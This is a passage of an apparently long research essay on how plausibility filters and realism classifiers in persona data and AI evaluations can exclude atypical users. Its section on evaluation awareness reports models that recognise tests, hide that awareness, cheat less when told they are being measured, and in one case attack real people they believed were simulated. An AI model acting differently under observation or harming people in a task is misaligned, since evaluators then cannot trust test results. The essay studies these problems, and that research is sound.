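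The studies so far measure data, scores and ratings. There is less evidence about how finished models treat unusual people, and one recent result is not what one might expect. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) examines what chatbots assume about their users. It uses 150 invented personas: 50 stereotypical, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, 50 counter-stereotypical, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and 50 neutral.

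Twelve models received three facts about each persona and performed six tasks, such as suggesting a birthday gift or describing the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7 then sorted 143,616 claims about the users by how well the three facts supported them. A human annotator checked 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude 95% of the time on whether a claim had enough support.

| Personas | Claims based on a stereotype | Claims with no basis at all | Total unsupported |
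|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

Every model made fewer unsupported claims about the counter-stereotypical personas than about the stereotypical ones, with a gap of 4 to 10.5 percentage points. A model told that someone teaches small children and can lift 500 pounds apparently relies less on what it associates with teachers. The facts given for these personas may also have been more distinctive, which would have given the models more to say without guessing. That could explain why the models made almost as many unsupported claims about the neutral personas as about the stereotypical ones.

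The result doesn't show that models serve unusual users better. Sun and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the three facts did not justify it, even if it was true. A guess based on a stereotype is more likely to be true of a stereotypical person, so the counter-stereotypical personas could have had fewer unsupported claims but more false ones. The study also used invented people, about half of them written by a language model, and it didn't compare models with different training data.

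### Reasons to expect little harm

Filtering may help the people it makes rarer in the data. If a persona is a strict vegetarian in one line and loves steak in another, its preference pairs will contradict each other, and a reward model trained on many such pairs may learn to ignore profiles. That would hurt the grandmother more than most users, because a chatbot that ignores her profile will treat her as an ordinary pensioner. Preference labels are often unreliable too. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examined public preference datasets and found that, in most kinds of task, an independent reward model scored the preferred answer below the rejected one in a noticeable share of pairs. It recommends filtering by reward, though some of those pairs may reflect uncommon preferences.

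General ability can also help a model with people who are rare in its training data. A model that understands pensions and childcare can probably advise a pensioner with schoolchildren even if it has seen few examples of one, provided she mentions the children. Occhipinti and colleagues found some support for this. When given no profile, larger instruction-tuned models matched human ratings better than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher than their base versions. The researchers attribute this to a better understanding of the texts, which raised scores for every group. But larger models were no better at adjusting to a particular group, so general ability seems to help more with what people have in common than with how they differ.

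No published experiment appears to have trained the same language model with and without a plausibility filter and compared the results for tail users, the atypical people who use an AI system. Qiao and colleagues compared training with and without a filter, but mostly on simulated clusters and images. Guha and colleagues did so with records of real people, but they trained prediction models for tasks such as lending, and none of their cleaning methods used a language model. How much a plausibility filter harms or helps tail users of a chatbot can therefore only be inferred, for now, from these related studies.

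## Realism filters and simulated users in AI evaluation

Developers could test a finished model on atypical users to find out whether it serves them badly. In many tests, however, a language model plays the user, and a realism filter may check its messages for anything implausible. If the filter rejects messages that portray unusual people, the test can miss the same users who were missing from the training data.

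Evaluators still have a good reason to want realism. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the result is poor evidence of how it will treat real people.

### Models that recognise a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

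A model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 had an easy way to cheat on a task and did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days, and few real tests include such a plain disclosure.

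Anthropic looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, this awareness seemed to influence a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

Counting how often a model mentions a test only partly shows how often it recognizes one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think tank article, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

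Models also mistake real people for simulated ones. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They studied hacking, but a chatbot might also mistake an unusual real user for an invented one and take the request less seriously.

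Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An unrealistic test can still reveal a fault. Realism matters more when a model behaves well, because the evaluator has to decide whether the model would also behave well outside the test.

### Petri's realism classifier

An evaluator starts an audit with Petri by supplying a seed instruction, which is a short description of a scenario. A language model called the auditor then invents a user, writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tools, such as a file search. The model under test, called the target, responds, and a third model judges the transcript.

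Anthropic added a realism classifier to Petri in January 2026. The classifier, a prompted language model, checks the auditor's action at each turn. If an action seems too implausible, the classifier sends it back to the auditor to rewrite before the target sees it.

Many scenarios need unrealistic elements, such as contradictory goals or unusual access to secrets, to provoke the behaviour the evaluator wants to study. The classifier should ignore these elements and flag avoidable cues, including inconsistent tool results, obvious traps and "implausible user behavior". Anthropic admits that the boundary is not always clear and that the classifier sometimes flags too much or too little.

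Anthropic also edited the seed instructions by hand, then ran audits of ten target models with two auditors. Three models judged each transcript. The table shows how much evaluation awareness fell in the Claude models.

| Change to Petri | Median relative drop in evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Edited seed instructions | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

If a model had voiced suspicion in 20% of audits, a relative drop of 47.3% would lower that rate to about 10.5%. Two independent changes of these sizes would together lower the rate by about 51%, so the classifier and the edits seem to remove mostly different cues.

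The figures cover only cases where the model stated its suspicion. Anthropic expected unstated awareness to fall too but had no firm evidence of how much. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, although several took less initiative. Anthropic thinks this is probably because some models missed the traps, which the more realistic scenarios hid among mundane material.

The classifier is optional and off by default in the current version of the tool. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an evaluator who turns it on can set the minimum realism score, which defaults to 0.6.

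### How a rewrite could change an unusual user

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot gives sound advice to the grandmother from the first section. The auditor, writing as her, says in one message that she has no children under 18, and in the next asks how her pension affects the support she can claim for the two schoolchildren who live with her. The classifier could flag this as implausible, and the auditor might respond by changing the story so that the children only visit at weekends or the user is their 40-year-old mother.

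The audit would then finish normally, but it would test the chatbot on a more ordinary user. An evaluator who read only the finished conversation would see nothing wrong with it.

Because the classifier checks every turn, a small difference in how often it flags people can add up. Suppose it flags 2% of an ordinary user's messages and 10% of an unusual user's, and the flags are independent. Over 30 messages, the chance of at least one rewrite would be 45% for the ordinary user and 96% for the unusual one.

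No published study appears to have measured how often Petri's classifier flags atypical people or what the rewrites do to them. The effect may be small. Many of the flags are probably for real mistakes by the auditor, and a capable model may not flag a grandmother raising schoolchildren as unrealistic, since GPT-4 accepted her profile in PERSONA.

Anthropic's hand edits suggest a gentler way to make the grandmother believable. They often added background and specific, varied names and places, so the auditor had less to invent. If the seed instruction explained that she had taken in her daughter's children, the classifier would be less likely to flag her as unrealistic. The evaluator could also define her household as part of the task, which the classifier should preserve.

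### What more realistic audits leave out

There is better evidence that making audits more realistic changes what they test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the target model criticise each of the auditor's planned actions. The auditor revised the action, and the copy then picked the version that seemed most like ordinary use.

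The target model compared an audit with a real conversation and chose which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it chose the audit. If the model could not tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

| Target model | Win rate with ordinary Petri | Win rate after criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
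| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The revised audits were more convincing, but the models still recognised most of them. In a related experiment, however, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, judged the audit more realistic than the real conversation in 66% of pairs with ordinary Petri and in 83% after revision. A filter that used Haiku to discard the less realistic conversation in each pair would usually have discarded the real one.

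Ahlqvist and colleagues used the same 20 real conversations from WildChat throughout the main comparison. A group that makes up 1% of users has an 82% chance of being absent from a random sample of that size. The win rate therefore measures whether an audit resembles a few real conversations, and an audit with an unusual user could score badly even if it were accurate.

The revised audits, which were meant to be more realistic, were longer, more gradual and less overt, and they left out blunt harmful requests. GPT-5.5 had complied with such requests more than the other targets, which is one reason its score for worrying behaviour fell. Some real users do make blunt harmful requests, so the lower score doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 would be safe with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose because the revised audits hid harmful requests inside routine work and the model often complied with them.

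The audits also followed their seed instructions less closely, with the score for GPT-5.5 falling from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced this drop to GPT-5.5's criticism, which took the audit's purpose into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. If the purpose were to test an unusual user, such criticism might gradually make the user more ordinary. The score does not show whether that happened, because it measures how well the audit followed the instruction as a whole.

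Some other improvements in realism make the surroundings more believable without judging the user or changing the user's traits. For tests of coding agents, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the models inside software that real programmers use, such as Claude Code, instead of having the auditor imitate it. Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate rose from 9% to 21%, though most other models' rates rose by only one to three percentage points.

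### Edge cases that people find implausible

Human raters can also give low realism scores to the cases that a test needs. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) presents a benchmark of 904 scenarios that pressure models to lie, manipulate or misbehave in other ways. People reviewed every machine-written scenario for realism before including it. The researchers then asked 100 participants to rate 100 of the scenarios from 1 to 5 on five qualities, with five people rating each scenario.

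Clarity received the highest average, 4.35, and plausibility the lowest, 3.86. Petrova and Burden explain that some scenarios attack the model, for example by trying to trick it into ignoring its rules, and that such edge cases "are essential for alignment evaluation but naturally score lower on plausibility".

The benchmark includes these scenarios, but a strict filter might have removed them. The standard deviation of the plausibility ratings was 0.46. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a minimum rating of 3.5 would remove about 22% of scenarios, probably including many of the attacks. Every family of models tested was weak at resisting attacks, so removing those scenarios would have made the models look safer than they are.

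Petrova and Burden wrote about attacks, but the same problem could arise with atypical people. They defined plausibility as how likely a scenario is in real AI use. A rater who answers that question accurately has to give a rare user a low score, even if the user is real and the messages are entirely natural. They also asked a separate question about naturalness, which avoids some of this problem because it concerns how the exchange feels, not how common it is.

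### Simulated customers compared with real ones

Even without a filter, a simulated user may represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Both groups interacted with the same AI agent, which handled orders, returns and exchanges for an online shop. The tasks came from τ-Bench, a popular test of such agents. An attempt succeeded if the agent made exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gave the customer all the required information.

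The researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. Each participant tried four of them, with GPT-4o again as the agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. They measured how well the simulated users predicted each group's results with a calibration error:

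calibration error = sum over difficulty levels of w × |success with people − success with simulated users|

Here w is the share of the group's attempts at that level. An error of zero means the simulation predicted the group's success rate at every level.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
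| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

With simulated users, the agent succeeded 50% of the time, because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks from each level. That average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. An evaluator who saw only the simulated result would not know that the agent served AAVE speakers much worse.

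Errors in opposite directions also cancelled out in the average. On tasks where the agent had failed every time with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans.

Part of this error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. With only five runs, a task that the agent can complete 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing every run and looking impossible. If the simulated users had repeated the tasks, they too would probably have done better on the "impossible" ones. But this can't explain why the error was so much larger for AAVE speakers, because the researchers used the same simulated results for both groups.

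The difference in success remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty. It may not come from dialect alone, since the two groups also differed by race and perhaps in other ways. The agent's mistakes suggest some misunderstanding. It took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English.

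The gap in success between the dialects was about eight points among people aged 18 to 34 and nearly 19 among those aged 55 and over. A simulation that performs reasonably on average for older people and for AAVE speakers could still be wrong about older AAVE speakers. The estimate is uncertain because that group had only 22 participants. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

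The simulated users also used polite expressions in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Two changes made the simulation more realistic for one group but less realistic for another. Telling the simulated users to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving them a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyans.

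A filter that rejected polite users as artificial could have a similar effect. AAVE speakers aged 55 and over used polite expressions in 24.0% of their messages, compared with 17.4% for those aged 18 to 34, and older participants generally wrote longer messages. Jeong and colleagues scored how user-like a message was with a judge that gave higher scores to short, casual messages. Such a judge might therefore favour simulated users who write like younger people.

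People also made more mistakes than the simulated users. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. Real customers sometimes misunderstood the instructions or followed only part of them. If a filter rejects such confusion as implausible, it will remove a common cause of agents' failures in practice.

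The agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have been better at explaining what it wanted, or it may have seen some of the tasks during training. Newer agents may also understand more dialects than GPT-4o, the only agent in the study.

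### What a simulated person in crisis should resemble

Realism is harder to define when there is no suitable group of real conversations for comparison. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how safely chatbots respond to people who may be at risk of suicide. A language model plays 100 personas, 90 with a low, medium or high level of risk and ten with none.

Within each level of risk, the developers assigned age, financial stress, social isolation and other traits independently and at random, so rare combinations could appear. Language models then wrote the biographies and suggested opening phrases, and clinicians checked the finished list for accuracy and representativeness. That check may have removed some unusual people along with the impossible ones, but it also drew on knowledge that a language model may lack.

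The first simulated users wrote polished paragraphs, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot at length. To make them more realistic, Belli and colleagues told them to end the conversation if they felt they would get no more good information. Many then left in apparent frustration.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to assess 90 conversations from an earlier version of the test, which had only ten personas. Three clinicians read each conversation. They largely agreed on how safely the chatbot had responded, with a reliability of 0.77 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They gave mixed ratings of how realistic the simulated users seemed.

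Belli and colleagues doubt that such ratings are enough to establish realism, because it is "unclear" what the gold standard should be. Clinicians may know talk therapy best, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. Clinicians' experience also comes mostly from people who have sought care, and some people who confide in a chatbot never seek it.

Matching real chatbot conversations exactly would not produce a good safety test either, although they would be a closer comparison. Most users are not at risk of suicide, and some who are mention it only indirectly. Bentley and colleagues deliberately varied how openly their personas disclosed suicidal thoughts. A filter that keeps direct statements because they are typical of chatbot users could remove the vague hints that a chatbot most needs to detect.

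Belli and colleagues left race out of the personas and withheld the personas' names from the model because they feared it would act out stereotypes. That precaution is reasonable, since LLM judges exaggerated the views of Black annotators in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues. But it also means the test can't show whether a chatbot responds less safely to people of a particular race. The personas also mainly reflect the United States, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that no number of them could capture the full variety of human experience.

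### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can avoid inventing users by replaying real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two recent methods. In a simulated deployment, the evaluator removes identifying details from a real conversation, cuts it off before one of the chatbot's replies and has a new model write that reply. Models showed signs of evaluation awareness in simulated deployments about as often as in ordinary use. The other method, LURE, replays a record of an agent's real work and adds a test request at the end.

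A real user's words can include combinations of traits that no developer thought to simulate, and nobody has to decide in advance whether that user is plausible. But the user in LURE's final request is still artificial, and starting a simulation with real messages does not make the rest convincing. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and had the auditor invent the rest. Even with the best single method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 judged the original session more realistic more than 80% of the time.

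Real conversations can also look like tests, because some users may be trying out the model and others may ask questions that resemble exam or benchmark items. Suppose an evaluator used a test detector as a realism filter, and it mistook 5% of real conversations for tests. The evaluator would discard those conversations and could not tell from the error rate alone how many came from atypical people.

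Replay works best for a single reply, because the user's next recorded message responds to the old model's answer and may make no sense after the new model's. If the new model asks the grandmother whether she has legal custody of the children, the record contains no reply. The evaluator has to stop there or let a simulated user continue, and the simulated user may have no information about her beyond what is in the conversation.

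Removing identifying details from conversations may affect unusual people most. Someone's age, job and family situation are more likely to identify them if few others share the combination. A careful developer might therefore delete the details that make a conversation useful for testing how a model treats atypical people. Conversations that users have not allowed the developer to keep or study will be missing altogether.

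Rare users are also easy to miss in a random sample. If a type of user accounts for one conversation in 100,000, an evaluator needs to replay about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including one, unless the evaluation has a separate quota for unusual cases. No sample of past conversations includes people who have never used the product. If the grandmother tried the chatbot once, received advice meant for an ordinary pensioner and gave up, the records may contain her first question but not those she would have asked later.

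## How to test and redesign a plausibility filter

A developer can test whether a plausibility filter rejects atypical people by running it on records of real people. Every rejection is then an error in either the filter or the record. The test needs only public data and a few thousand calls to the judge.

### Building the test

The records can come from census microdata, such as the public files of the American Community Survey. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a study of privacy in AI agents that remember their users, builds suitable profiles from these files. Each profile takes its 24 traits from one respondent and details about spouses and children from other records in the same household, so a real pensioner raising schoolchildren would keep her own income and family. The developer then writes each profile in the pipeline's usual format, since a judge may treat a table and a paragraph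 differently.

The next step is to group the records by rarity. Counting how many people share every trait works badly, because it also picks out people whom nobody would find odd, such as the 43-year-old salesman who cycles to work outside the rush hour. It is more useful to compare how often two traits occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

lift = P(a and b) / [P(a) × P(b)]

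Suppose 20% of adults are retired and 25% live with schoolchildren. If the traits were unrelated, 5% of adults would have both. If only 0.5% do, the lift is 0.1. The developer can score each record by the lowest lift among its pairs of traits. Some people are unusual only in a combination of three or more traits, so it helps to group records by larger combinations too.

A test should run the filter with the exact prompt, model version and settings that the pipeline uses. The prompt in *Demographic Pluralism* asks whether a combination is "likely to exist in the real population" of a country. If the model takes that question literally, it should accept any combination that at least one resident has. But the prompt also tells the model to consider whether the combination is "a realistic segment of the population", which could lead it to reject groups for being small. A test with a paraphrased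 prompt might miss this effect.

A filter that accepts everything has no false rejections, so the test also needs planted contradictions. The developer can take other real records and change a field in each so that nobody could fit the result, for example by making a mother younger than her daughter. It is useful to plant both random errors and systematic ones, which repeat the same mistake, as Liu and colleagues did in their tests of Picket. Swapping fields between people at random is less suitable, because the result may describe someone who could exist.

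The table shows invented results for two filters.

| Records | Share of population | Filter A rejects | Filter B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common combinations | 80% | 1% | 4% |
| Unusual combinations | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Rare combinations | 5% | 16% | 6% |
| Planted contradictions | – | 92% | 90% |

Filter A rejects about 2% of real people overall and filter B about 4%, and A catches slightly more contradictions. A developer who looked only at those totals would choose A, even though it rejects nearly three times as many people with rare combinations as B does.

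### How many records the test needs

For a rejection rate p measured on n randomly chosen records, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

If a filter rejects 34 of 400 records, the rejection rate is 8.5%, the same rate PERSONA reports for its own candidates. The margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 5.8% and 11.2%.

This formula is no use if the filter rejects nothing, because it gives a margin of zero. The developer can instead ask how high the true rate could be if there were still a 5% chance of seeing no rejections. For 300 records,

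(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

which gives a p of about 1%. The limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 records without a single rejection.

Comparisons between groups need more data. With 400 records in each group, rejection rates of 8.5% and 15% differ by 6.5 points, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the gap is probably real. The developer would need about 3,400 records per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 8.5% and 10.5%.

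Each rarity group needs its own sample, because 400 people drawn from the whole population would include only about four from a group that makes up 1% of it. Sampling one person per household is also best, since relatives share many traits. Asking the judge about each record five times shows how stable its verdicts are but doesn't increase the sample size.

Testing three groups of 400 and another 400 planted contradictions takes 1,600 calls. PersonaFactory's judge screened almost 800,000 candidates, so a test of this size would have added about 0.2% to its workload.

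### What one filter rejected

*Demographic Pluralism* gives an idea of what such a test might find, because it prints its prompt and an example of the groups that passed. The method divides each country's population into groups and predicts their answers to survey questions. Across 28,763 country-question pairs, the language model rejected 49% of the 1,784,375 groups with a weight above zero.

The printed example is a question for Belgians about Germany's influence in the European Union, with groups that combine age, sex, education and religion. The model kept Christians and people without a religion at every age and level of education, but it rejected all Muslims with higher education and all Muslims aged 65 or over. Belgium has many Muslims in both groups.

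Each weight is a product of separate shares, so one can calculate the weights of the missing groups. Muslims made up about 5.9% of the population before the filter and 2.5% afterwards. Size alone does not explain which groups the model rejected. It kept one group of women over 65 with a weight of 0.015% but rejected Muslim men under 65 with higher education, whose weight was nearly 70 times as large.

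The harm to the predictions may be limited. The method's most accurate version gives every remaining group the same weight, so Muslims make up four of the 29 groups, or 14%, which is more than their real share. But all four groups consist of people under 65 without higher education. The method predicted national opinion better than its main competitor, although the researchers did not test it without the filter. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023, for intermediate steps, and a current model might make fewer such mistakes. The researchers acknowledge in their ethics statement that the filter "can exclude valid minority intersections".

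The researchers also searched two international surveys for real people who matched the groups they had kept. They found matches for 79% of the groups, and the rest were in 17 countries without public microdata. So where data existed, all the groups they kept apparently described real people. Searching the same surveys for the rejected groups could show how many of those also described real people, but the study does not report such a search.

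### Why microdata are an imperfect standard

Statistical offices change some records before releasing them. They edit answers that seem to conflict, as the Census Bureau did with same-sex spouses. They also alter data to protect privacy, and *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* notes that the American files have such limits. Top-coding replaces the highest values, such as very large incomes, with a cap or an average. Swapping exchanges details between households in different places, which can create a combination of details that no real person has.

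These changes can bias the test in either direction. If the filter rejects a person created by swapping, the test wrongly counts this as a false rejection. If an edit makes an unusual person look ordinary, the test misses a rejection that the original record would have triggered.

A developer can at least work out a range for the share of genuine records that the filter rejects. Suppose the filter rejects 8.5% of a group's records, and 2% of the group's records are wrong. If the filter caught every wrong record, it rejected 6.5 of every 98 genuine ones, or 6.6%. If it caught none, it rejected 8.7% of the genuine ones. For very small groups, where most apparent members can be errors, the range may be too wide to be useful.

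Codes in the files mark many of the edited answers. Leaving out every marked record makes the remaining data more reliable, but it also removes real people whose answers an edit program wrongly treated as contradictory, so it makes sense to calculate the rate with and without the marked records.

### Rules for impossible people only

The most cautious redesign is to reject only structural zeros, the combinations that no one can have. In *MatrAIx*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) generated about ten billion persona records this way. When their program chooses a value v for a trait, it uses

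chance of v ∝ π(v) × r(v) × m(v)

where π is the value's share in the whole population, r raises or lowers that share to suit the person's other traits, and m is 0 for a forbidden combination and 1 for any other. Rarity affects only r, so the program produces rare people seldom but does not exclude them.

Their worked example is the English proficiency of a North American whose main language is English. In the illustrative figures, the chance of "basic" English falls from 30% to 2.8%, and the chance of "none" falls to zero. Even ruling out "none" might exclude a real person, such as someone who has lost the use of language after a stroke. A developer can look for such cases by running the rules on records of real people and examining every record that breaks one.

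After generation, the program checked the records against 21 rules and rejected 239,310 of them, or about one in 42,000. This rate isn't comparable with those of language model filters, because most contradictions had already been prevented before the check. Rules of this kind take little compute and are predictable and easy to criticise. But they can't detect contradictions in the text of a biography, and they don't reduce the number of possible combinations that a poor generator produces too often.

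*ProfileFoundry* (2026), a collection of invented people for testing AI agents, checks individual profiles separately from the population as a whole. The first check tests whether each profile obeys the declared rules, and all 90,000 profiles from five countries passed. The second compares the shares of age groups, education levels and marital statuses with public tables.

### Labels and reference data

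A developer who wants to keep a language model as judge can add a label for rare cases, as Inoshita and Harada did with "rare but plausible". This takes almost no work, and the test with real records can show whether it helps. If the model still labels attested people "implausible", the new label has not fixed the problem. The model may also give the middle label to many of the planted contradictions, which it should have rejected.

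Reference data can correct some of the judge's mistakes. If a profile's combination of attributes appears in a large survey, the developer can keep the profile even if the judge rejects it. If the combination is missing, it is safest to leave the judge's decision unchanged, because a 5% sample missed the combinations of 43.6% of Koreans.

How well personas fit the reference data also depends on which data the developer chooses. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) compares NVIDIA's Korean personas with official statistics from different months and under different definitions of the population. The personas stay the same while the real population changes, so the fit found in a single comparison can be mistaken for a permanent property of the dataset.

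*Amalgam* (2026) shows a model several real households, then has it rate an invented one from 1 to 5 for how real it seems. The model can compare the invented household with real ones instead of relying only on its general impression, but a few random households will mostly be ordinary. If ten are chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that none belongs to a type that makes up 1% of households. A developer could deliberately include some unusual ones.

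It may be simpler to avoid judging combinations of traits at all. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) draws age, education, occupation, income and other traits from their joint distribution in census data, and a language model then writes the rest of the persona. The judge only needs to check what the model wrote. This method can still miss rare people who are absent from the data.

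### Keeping what the filter flags

Deletion is hard to reverse, so a filter can mark doubtful records instead of deleting them. In Li and colleagues' *MatrAIx*, post-processing leaves the original records unchanged and stores a list of rejected records and a report of the rule responsible. A developer who later finds a bad rule can restore the people it excluded.

Weights can then replace some of the yes-or-no decisions. Reweighting uses the keep rates measured in the test with real records. Filter A in the earlier example kept 99% of common records and 84% of rare ones, so counting each surviving rare record 1.18 times restores the original ratio of rare to common records. Giving doubtful records less weight corrects a group's size but not its average, as in the earlier pay example.

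A developer can publish rejected profiles of invented people with little risk. Publishing real people's rejected profiles could reveal the records that are easiest to recognise, so for real people a developer should release only counts of rejections by group and by reason.

People who know the circumstances can judge cases that a model or a general reviewer may get wrong. *Synonymix* (2026), which merges parts of real life stories into new ones, warns that this may produce improbable people, such as a "chronically-ill 90 year-old" who "enjoys tennis", and suggests further constraints to prevent it. But many 90-year-olds have a chronic illness such as high blood pressure, and someone can enjoy tennis on television. A nurse who works with old people would probably keep the profile.

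Expert review is expensive, but a random sample of 400 rejected profiles is enough to estimate the percentage that were reasonable to within five points. Mixing in accepted profiles, without telling the reviewers which are which, would show whether they are simply agreeing with the filter.

### Quotas for rare cases

A test set can include a higher proportion of atypical people than the population does. In a random set of 1,000 users, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about ten members. If a chatbot helps 60% of them, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points. If the developer includes 200 members instead, the margin is under seven points. The developer can report the group's result separately and give the group its true 1% weight in the overall score.

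*Persona Generators* argues for this kind of coverage because rare users with extreme behaviour can cause the most serious failures but hardly affect an average. Personas from its best generator covered 82% of the range of possible answers on questionnaires not used during development, compared with 73% for NVIDIA's American personas. A developer can later resample such a set to match a real population.

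A model asked for unusual people may write caricatures. A quota of 200 pensioners with schoolchildren is of little use if they are all poor, selfless grandmothers. Drawing the quota from survey records reduces this problem, because real members of a group differ in income, health and opinions. But a language model still has to play them, and it may exaggerate the trait they were selected for.

### Personas with traits that seem to clash

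A persona that passes the filter can still become ordinary when a model plays it. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) presents QuirkyMind, a method for preventing this. It trains a model to follow a given persona whose opinions differ from what its background suggests, such as a climate activist who supports nuclear energy, but it doesn't decide which personas to keep.

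The method represents a person's background both as the original text and as a short numerical summary of its meaning. Over several rounds of simulated dialogue, training moves the model's internal representation of the person towards the answer the person actually gave and away from the other options. A separate step trains the model to put the answer into words. Small added components then adapt the model to particular tasks without changing the original language model.

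Chu and colleagues used answers from the American Trends Panel, a series of surveys by the Pew Research Center. They call an answer incongruous if it differs from the most common one in the person's group. By this definition, 61% of their 9,106 cases were incongruous, so people often disagree with their group on a particular question.

Mistral's accuracy on incongruous cases rose from 26.8% with a plain prompt to 38.2% with the full method, and its accuracy on the other cases rose from 28.5% to 40.6%. The gain was almost as large for atypical opinions as for typical ones, but the model still got most answers wrong. Some of the gain may come from the extra dialogue, which the plain prompt didn't include. The results for Llama are less clear, because its accuracy on politics is 48.4% in the main results but 17.9% and 12.3% when the researchers split the cases into the two groups. These figures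 can't all be right.

The method can still produce caricatures. On a set of everyday invented personas, it produced more varied output than a model with standard fine-tuning and distinguished individuals better, but its score for exaggerating stereotypes was higher, at 0.862 compared with 0.725. In about an eighth of the roughly 400 failures the researchers examined, the model turned a person's conflicting views into one consistent outlook. They suspect that their training for consistency sometimes penalises real contradictions. The surveys are American, so the method may work differently elsewhere.

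### When a stricter filter helps a small group

Removing some records can be better for the people the data describes than keeping them all. In the earlier example of 100 genuine records among 1,100, keeping only the records that tax files confirm would exclude five real people but reduce the share of errors from 91% to about a third. The filter would make a study of the group's income or health much more accurate.

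The benefit depends on the tax files, because a judge given only the unusual combination would remove genuine members along with errors. For real records, this is a good reason to pay for a second source before making a filter more lenient. Leniency is easier to justify for invented people in a test set, where an occasional odd profile does less damage.

### Privacy and rare records

The people whom a plausibility filter is most likely to reject are also the easiest to identify. Suppose a statistical office has these figures for the pensioners in a small town:

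| Income | No schoolchildren at home | Schoolchildren at home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
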